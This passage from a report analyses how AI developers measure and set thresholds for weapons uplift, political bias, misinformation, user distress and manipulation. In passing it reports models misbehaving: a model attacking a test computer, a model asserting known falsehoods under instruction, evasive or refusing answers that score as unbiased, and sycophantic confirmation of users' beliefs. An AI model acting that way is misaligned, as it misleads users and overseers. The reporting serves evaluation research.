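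This threshold also doesn't fit well with the developers' claim that they test for catastrophic abilities before release and monitor for other harms afterwards. Testing a model on its own can't measure how much it speeds up a company's research, so METR had to look at what happened once the company's staff were using the models, as one would for a diffuse harm.

### Objections from safety engineering

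Critics doubted the thresholds well before Anthropic did. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) identifies six measurement problems in these policies and recommends ways to make their measures more valid and reliable. A test is valid if it measures what its designers say it measures (construct validity), and reliable if it gives much the same result each time. The biology evidence shows how hard it is to achieve both. A developer can easily repeat a question set and get a consistent score, but that score is weak evidence about laboratory work. The laboratory trial came much closer to the real question, but nine successes among 153 people are too few for a reliable result.

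In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly that AI companies have lowered the standard of safety by replacing established methods with vaguer ones of their own. Like Stelling and colleagues, they point to fields such as nuclear power, where the limit on acceptable harm is set first. Much of their paper concerns military uses of AI, but the objection also applies to OpenAI and Google, because both decide for themselves when the remaining risk is acceptable.

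Pumps and valves fail often enough for nuclear engineers to know their failure rates and combine them into a risk estimate for a whole reactor. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks. The lack of data explains why an AI company can't calculate the risk precisely, but not why it hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and their results support the critics on this point. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best practices already in the other frameworks. Companies could therefore improve a great deal without any scientific advance. But the researchers graded policies, not tests. Anthropic could have written a perfect limit on acceptable risk in 2025 and still not known whether Opus 4 exceeded it.

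### What a rough line can do

The best reply to the critics is that a threshold can be useful even if nobody can say exactly when a model crosses it. Anthropic began preparing its stricter protections after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold but showed improvement on the relevant tasks. By the time it released Opus 4, it had built automated filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model. Anthropic says its policy led it to do this work, and that other companies have since adopted similar filters.

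Anthropic is not an impartial judge of its own policy, but others also favour acting early. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. The organiser of the laboratory trial thinks companies should build and test safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop. Starting early also gives a company time to reduce how often its filters block scientists' harmless questions.

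A rough threshold works best, however, when the precautions are affordable. Anthropic says it could put its 2025 protections in place at a reasonable cost. The next steps are much harder. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND finding that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and would probably need government help. Few companies will take on such a burden because of a test result they can't interpret, and Anthropic turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations before any model had triggered them.

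OpenAI's delay of Astra is a partial exception, but the company had stronger evidence than anyone has had in biology. Astra had attacked a test computer, which is very nearly the dangerous act itself, whereas answering a biology question is several difficult steps away from a biological attack.

### A limit based on prediction

In late 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much more exact kind of threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of limits on AI's abilities relative to people's, and a company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before going past each one. Their intended measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten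 equally likely ones, and a lower number means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. This can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to rely more on that kind of training.

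Developers have not yet found a measure that is both precise and closely tied to a particular danger. Perplexity is easy to measure but only loosely connected to any such danger. Whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon is the right question, but nobody can answer it with much precision.

Catastrophic capabilities can therefore be measured, but less precisely than a sharp threshold requires. Developers can often show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did for hacking in 2025, and in cybersecurity they can sometimes show that a model has one. In biology, companies adopted the strict safeguards of 2025 because they couldn't rule out a danger. That was reasonable, but it makes it harder to exclude diffuse harms on the grounds that tests for them are too imprecise, since these companies have already accepted that a threshold doesn't need an exact measurement.

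## How well bias, misinformation and emotional harm can be measured

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic now test new models for political bias, false answers and replies that encourage unhealthy attachment. These tests measure a model's behaviour fairly well, but the effects of that behaviour on people are much harder to measure, more so for some harms than for others.

### Bias

A paired-prompt test checks whether a model treats two matching requests alike. A tester might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and then, in a new conversation, for one against it. If the first essay has three paragraphs of evidence and the second has only a few bullet points, the model has favoured one side. The method's main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to decide who is right about the minimum wage.

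Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers to each pair were similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic regards as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

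Claude graded its own responses, which could bias the results. When GPT-5 regraded some of the pairs, the two models agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This shows that the grading is reliable, but the two models could agree because they make the same mistakes. The companies' percentages are also less comparable than they look, because Claude ran with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the result, so GPT-5's 89% may not reflect what ChatGPT users see.

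OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, describes a test that varies the slant of the question. Each of its 100 topics has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user describes an invasion and demands to know why the military isn't stopping it. A grading model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

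Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All of them stayed close to neutral on calm questions but became moderately biased on charged ones, especially liberal ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so zero isn't a realistic target.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Both figures would be correct, and a company setting a limit would have to choose between them.

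Bias can also be measured by asking readers whether a model seems slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. A model could do well on paired prompts and still seem slanted, because putting equal effort into two essays is a different idea of fairness from sounding neutral to readers. Anthropic accepts that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

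### Scoring well by not answering

A model can also look unbiased by saying very little. If it refuses to write either essay about the minimum wage, it has treated both sides the same. Anthropic therefore counts refusals separately. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as a form of bias.

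Counting refusals doesn't catch every evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed even though one of them seemed helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4, which also had the lowest score.

Tests for social stereotypes have the same weakness. A common design uses a short story that leaves out the important fact. For example, a man and a woman leave a meeting early, and one of them has to collect a sick child from school. The model is asked which one, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that always answers "I can't tell" gets full marks, whatever it would have guessed if forced to choose. Test designers therefore add versions that include the missing fact, such as that the school had phoned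 the man. That model gets these wrong, and so does one that ignores the fact and picks the woman.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of this kind, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Even a good score would be weak evidence that the hiring tool described earlier is fair, because an employer who wants 300 applicants ranked will not accept "I can't tell". Only a test with matched applications for that job would show whether the tool is fair, and a developer can't test every job in advance.

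### False answers and false beliefs

Misinformation can mean that a model states something false or that people come to believe something false. Developers have good tests for the first and almost none for the second.

A factual benchmark tests a model on questions with known answers, without letting it look anything up. The model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

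A net score can hide a change that matters to users. For example, out of 100 questions, an old model might get 60 right and 10 wrong and decline 30, while a new one gets 65 right and 15 wrong and declines 20. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, both models score 50, although the new one makes 50% more false statements. If the questions are about medicines and a wrong answer counts three times as much, the old model scores 30 and the new one 20. Scoring the models therefore requires someone to judge how bad a wrong answer is, in addition to the counts from the benchmark.

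A model can also assert things it knows to be false, which a quiz would not reveal, so developers need separate tests for honesty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a company instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it more often complied if it judged the harm to be low.

Quizzes also miss what may be the most common way for a chatbot to mislead people, which is to confirm what they already believe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic staff, searched 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's view of reality. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude invented facts less often than it enthusiastically confirmed the user's existing beliefs. The most common subject was what another person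 was thinking or feeling. A factual benchmark cannot include a question such as what a user's boss thinks of him, because no reference source has the answer.

The number of people who end up believing something false depends on much more than the model. Suppose a chatbot gives two users the same wrong date for an election. One checks the date and loses a minute, while the other puts it in a neighbourhood newsletter and 40 people miss the vote. A perfectly accurate model can also contribute to misinformation, because a person who wants to spread a lie can use it to write 50 fluent versions.

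To measure how misinformation affects society, researchers would have to know who saw a false claim, who believed it, who repeated it, and how many people would have believed it anyway. Persuasion experiments can show how a conversation changes participants' beliefs, but not what participants tell their friends afterwards. Developers are therefore largely right that this harm to society is hard to measure before release, though they could still set a limit on false answers about medicines.

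### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first detailed figures on distress among ChatGPT users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gives the share of weekly users who show each kind of warning sign. The last column converts those shares to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported around that time.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
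|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anything, because many people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

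The estimates are also sensitive to detector errors because the signs are so rare. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are too attached to the chatbot, a detector that finds 90% of them will flag 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about 1,000 people, and the company would report a prevalence of about 0.24%. If it wrongly flags 0.5% instead, that adds about 5,000, and the reported prevalence nearly triples to about 0.64% with no change in the users. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detector to a medical test for a rare disease, and says that its later figures may not be comparable with these.

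This is a problem for any limit on prevalence, because a company could cross the limit, or get back below it, just by adjusting its detector.

### Testing a model's replies

OpenAI can more easily measure how a model replies to distressed people than count them. It collects difficult conversations, defines good and bad replies with the help of clinicians, and grades each new model's answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the one from early October. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% in those involving delusions, psychosis or mania.

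A test that detects such a large change in seven weeks is useful for engineering. But OpenAI defined a good reply, trained the model towards that definition and then graded the result, so the score mainly shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so a pass mark of 97% is more precise than the judgements it is based on.

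OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, and confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that both were part of its safety review before release. It has since tried to account for danger that builds up over time. For example, a message asking how tall a bridge is looks harmless on its own, but not after three conversations about despair. OpenAI tested giving the model a summary of safety concerns from earlier conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those involving harm to others.

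The newest results look good but are hard to compare with older ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI draws the test cases from especially difficult conversations, so the error rates don't measure how often teenagers get a bad reply. It also warns that scores from different system cards generally can't be compared, because its policies, graders and test questions keep changing. A company has good reasons to make a test harder once models do well on it, but a threshold of 95% set for the old version can't be carried over to the new one.

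### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Better replies should help, but how much depends on how chatbots affect people. The best-known study of this is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

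People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have made them talk more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT every evening because of the breakup.

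Participants' loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than their assigned conditions did. A participant who started one point lonelier than another on a four-point scale was typically still about 0.9 points lonelier at the end. The randomly assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

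The average participant was 40 years old and used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day. The results are therefore weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but as Fang and colleagues point out, the season or the holidays could explain that. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared students who had a mental health app with students who didn't. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, probably because the students were making friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement. The result also shows that a well-designed AI product can reduce loneliness, so a test should be able to detect benefits as well as harm.

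*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to do an activity without AI, and checked daily that they did. Studies like this can separate the chatbot's effect from a person's earlier loneliness, at least over the few weeks for which people will follow instructions.

Slower effects are much harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Continued companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The study would understate the harm if the people doing worst were the least likely to reply, or overstate it if contented users had lost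 interest in surveys. It used a statistical correction for this, which depends on correctly modelling why people dropped out.

A year is also far longer than any company will wait before releasing a model. As with the laboratory trial of novices, developers could still use slow studies to check their quick tests of a model's replies, but nobody has yet shown how well the two kinds of results match.

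### Potential harm in real conversations

Companies can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A user who sends his girlfriend a message Claude wrote, word for word, might be disempowered in the third sense, or he might have said exactly what he meant with some help. The transcript usually doesn't show which, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

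Of the Claude conversations studied, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort reality. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot company could therefore lower its average rate just by attracting more programmers.

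In a smaller share of cases, the researchers found signs that the harm had happened. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, as shown by phrases such as "it wasn't me". Such signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But false positives could make the estimates too high, because another Claude model classified the conversations and the events are very rare.

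In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. New Claude models came out that month, but the mix of people who left ratings may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The data don't establish which of these explains the rise. Users also gave conversations with potential disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to measure the harm.

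### Disputed definitions

Social scientists have faced many of these difficulties over decades of measuring things like ideology and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should borrow methods from the social sciences. *Position* separates four things that evaluators often treat as one: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements.

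Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might narrow this to text about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then count particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out being called "inspirational", which they find demeaning. More careful counting wouldn't fix that, because the fault is in the definition. The measurement can also cause harm. A company that uses it to suppress demeaning text may block a disabled person who wants help writing about the insults they have received.

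Wallach and colleagues criticise two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a vague definition to a set of questions. The people hired to work on the tests had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Two models can score differently on such a test without anyone knowing what the difference means.

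The same criticism applies to capabilities. Tests of mathematical reasoning use different definitions of reasoning, and some scores depend on how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Studies of weapons uplift use different definitions of a novice. So a disputed definition isn't enough reason to leave a harm out of a framework.

People who argue about whether a biology student is a novice all want a biological attack to fail, so they can settle on a definition. It is harder to agree on a definition of political bias, because people often want different answers from the model and any definition will favour some of them. This conflict matters much less for emotional harm. Clinicians disagree about individual replies, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should encourage a teenager to give up his friends.

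### Whether missing thresholds reflect a choice

Critics conclude that tests exist where developers have chosen to invest, and that missing thresholds reflect the same choices. OpenAI's recent history supports them. In April 2025 its release process included no test for sycophancy. By the end of October the company had prevalence estimates, a test for emotional reliance, and more than 170 clinicians advising on its research. This progress came from OpenAI putting people to work on the problem after a public failure, rather than from a major advance in psychology.

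The broadest evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. The study examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly) for its detail on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

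That comparison somewhat favors the outsiders, because a paper that sets out to measure bias will describe its methods in detail, while a developer gets a zero for each of the seven subjects it doesn't mention. Changes over time are better evidence. Developers used to report the environmental impact of their models fairly often, but such reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. A lack of methods can't explain the drop, since developers had already shown they could measure this impact.

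Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation. But another said that bias depends so heavily on context that "there are no evals" for it, and a third found most social impacts vague and hard to measure compared with hate speech and other sensitive content. Reuel and colleagues conclude that there are no reliable methods for evaluating privacy and the working conditions of content moderators, while environmental reporting is limited mainly by developers' unwillingness to do it.

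Bias falls in between. The average score for how much detail developers reported on it dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only 11 models. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests for political bias soon afterwards. Both companies said they wanted people to trust their products, which fits the interviewee's remark about what gets an evaluation funded. That motive may be weaker for bias in hiring, because a job applicant whom a model ranks too low is not the customer and can't switch to another product.

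The study can't prove the critics' whole case. It covers only the tests that developers published, and they may have run others. It left out evaluations of risks such as biological weapons, so it doesn't show that companies neglected social harms in favor of those risks. Some members of the coalition had also worked on models in the sample. But the study makes it hard to argue that developers have measured everything they could.

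### From a score to a threshold

A developer can accept that it chose what to measure and still object that a score doesn't determine where to set a threshold. OpenAI found that its October 2025 model gave acceptable replies in 97.6% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance. That score doesn't show whether 97.6% is good enough, or whether 90% would have been.

To decide when the harm becomes unacceptable, OpenAI would have to know how often bad replies lead to injuries. If 2% of the 1.2 million people a week who may be too attached to ChatGPT got a bad reply, that would be 24,000 people a week. If one bad reply in 1,000 led to a grave injury, there would be about 1,250 such injuries a year. If it were one in a million, there would be about one. Existing studies don't show which rate is closer to the truth, and a limit that made sense at the first rate would be far too strict at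 the second.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks better tests will automatically produce thresholds. But it applies to catastrophic harms as well as diffuse ones, because companies also used judgement to set their thresholds for weapons. They could do the same for emotional reliance, for instance by choosing a pass mark.

Such a line would be more arbitrary than one for weapons if harm grows steadily as a model's replies get worse, rather than rising steeply as it may with attacks. A model that scores 94% would then be only slightly worse than one that scores 95%.

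Without a limit set in advance, though, a company has to decide what a bad result means after seeing it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 responded worse in some ways than earlier models when users talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions for its own app, Claude.ai. Those instructions don't protect people who use the models through another company's product. A limit set in advance could have specified whether it covered their conversations too.

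## Manipulation, a risk on which the frameworks disagree

At least two companies have set limits on manipulation in advance, but OpenAI and Google have reached opposite conclusions about it. OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework. Google, which has similar models and a similar framework, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Most manipulation works through small effects on many people, so by the developers' own reasoning it should be a poor fit for a threshold.

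Persuasion includes any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, in which the persuader gets around a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. A chatbot that tells a smoker the true odds of lung cancer is appealing to his reasoning, while one that tells him his children will stop loving him unless he buys a certain brand of nicotine gum today is manipulating him. Either might work, so counting the people who change their minds can't distinguish the two.

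Small effects on many people can also produce a sudden result. Suppose a campaign uses chatbots to talk to 10 million voters and persuades one in 500 to switch sides. Those 20,000 switches move the margin by 40,000 votes, because each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That would reverse the result of an election decided by 30,000 votes but not one decided by 300,000. The persuasion is diffuse, but any change in the result happens on a single night and may have effects for years. Whether the result changes depends on how close the election is as well as on the model.

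### OpenAI's persuasion levels

In its first framework, OpenAI rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. For persuasion, it compared the model with human persuaders. It reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce persuasion up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's output can match | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
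|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an average person | It would help biased journalism, political campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | "A country-wide change agent" | It could "dramatically affect elections" |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

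OpenAI could release a model only if its risk rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A high rating for persuasion would have blocked its release, as would a high rating for weapons. The rule was a full if-then commitment that covered persuasion, a largely diffuse harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, so persuasion alone determined its overall rating of medium. OpenAI had measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in three of 12 comparisons, which put it just over a threshold that OpenAI had registered before the test.

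OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the remaining effect was 0.8% for the conversations and slightly negative for the clips. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk.

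These tests were better than most biology tests at the time because they measured changes of opinion in real people, and because OpenAI had decided beforehand how to interpret the results.

Some later tests measured persuasion less directly. OpenAI (2024) also gave o1, a model released that December, a medium rating. One test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Human graders scored replies by models and by people for persuasiveness. Replies from o1, its smaller versions and GPT-4o all beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. But the graders judged only how persuasive a reply seemed, so the test did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

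In another test, with no human participants, a model played a con artist and tried to persuade GPT-4o to hand over some of its $100. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of the conversations but only 4% of the money available. The test measures how easily GPT-4o is fooled as much as how well o1 would do against a person.

No test of this kind could have shown that a model was a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI described scores above the 95th percentile on the Reddit test as clearly superhuman, but someone who can out-argue 95% of Reddit users is still far from being able to swing a national election. The company could tell low from medium fairly well, but it could tell medium from high much less reliably, and a high rating was what would have blocked a release.

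By February 2025, OpenAI was itself reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Its *deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, again gave a medium rating but argued that the real danger also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and repeat it over time. Deep research wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow and expensive to run, so anyone trying to persuade millions of people would probably choose a cheaper, faster model that wrote less.

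That is a serious problem for a capability threshold, which would hold back the model that argues best even if the cheap model is the dangerous one.

### Why OpenAI removed the category

Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

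For some kinds of persuasion, this is a good argument. A label on a faked photograph helps a voter no matter which company's model made it, whereas holding back one company's model prevents only the fakes that model would have made. But a label doesn't help someone who already knows they are talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's levels had covered conversations as well as articles, but its examples of society-wide solutions mostly concern content that people share.

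OpenAI also kept part of the old category. The first framework counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) as forms of persuasion. The 2025 version mentions both under its Research Categories, as steps towards a cyberattack or a model escaping its safeguards. OpenAI thus continued to track manipulation as a means to another catastrophe, but no longer as a risk that could be severe enough in itself.

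It could have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Those categories are for risks that it doesn't yet know how to assess, and in February it said it was still working out how to assess persuasion.

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions at the time. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher affiliated with Brookings and other institutes, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models were getting closer to it.

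OpenAI's published results give Bogen's suspicion only limited support. OpenAI had rated its models medium since GPT-4o, and deep research scored in the same range as GPT-4o on the Reddit test. These results don't suggest that a high rating was about to block a release. But the flat scores are weak evidence that persuasiveness had stopped rising, because a test on which every recent model beats most people has little room left to show improvement.

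A safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI, speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, since it is hard to test before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than a weapons attack. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the tests OpenAI had just been publishing. The second is better, because a model's ability to persuade can also be worth having. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

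### What the European code requires

European rules soon required OpenAI to deal with manipulation again. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in its final form in July 2025, three months after OpenAI decided that manipulation did not belong in the same list as biological weapons. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each.

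Successive drafts weakened the requirements for other diffuse harms. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that the draft at the time had turned mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy into a voluntary consideration. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside manipulation, but discrimination isn't among the four risks in the final text. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but a company needs no tier for discrimination if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not systemic.

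Ease of measurement is a poor explanation for keeping manipulation on the list and dropping bias. Tests for bias are at least as well developed as tests for manipulation, and a developer can run most bias tests without recruiting participants. A likelier reason is that manipulation can involve a hostile government and a particular election, which makes it look more like the other three risks on the list.

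OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code's list but treats manipulation differently from the rest. OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. For the other three risks, it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and describes three tiers with examples. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory", refers to a risk tier without describing one, and again prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

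Monitoring suits influence operations. If 500 accounts each ask a chatbot for a slightly different post against the same candidate, no single request looks unusual. The pattern is visible only when someone compares the accounts, so no test before release would find it. This argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that manipulates the person it is talking to, because developers can test for that.

The newness of the field is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory and likely to change substantially. The document is only a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain more. On the public evidence, though, the code's requirement for measurable tiers has so far led OpenAI to do little more than name the risk.

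### Google's threshold

Google sets its critical capability level for manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google kept this threshold in the April 2026 version of its framework, but noted that research on the subject is at an early stage and that the threshold may change a great deal.

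Under Google's wording, a model would not reach the level by writing thousands of fake news stories for someone else to post, because the readers never interact with the model. OpenAI's 2023 levels covered both this case and direct interaction. Google's wording is also no more exact than OpenAI's was, since it gives no number for "substantially" or for severe harm.

Google recommends the same level of security for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. It doesn't recommend stricter security, for two reasons. First, the harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, much as banks can respond to a new kind of fraud while the losses are still growing. Second, stricter security would slow Google's own research, and Google doesn't think the extra protection would justify slower research.

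OpenAI can leave a correctable harm out of its framework altogether because the harm is slow, while Google treats slowness as a reason to choose cheaper safeguards within its framework. If Google is right, the speed of a harm can determine how strict the "then" half of a commitment should be without determining whether there should be a commitment at all.

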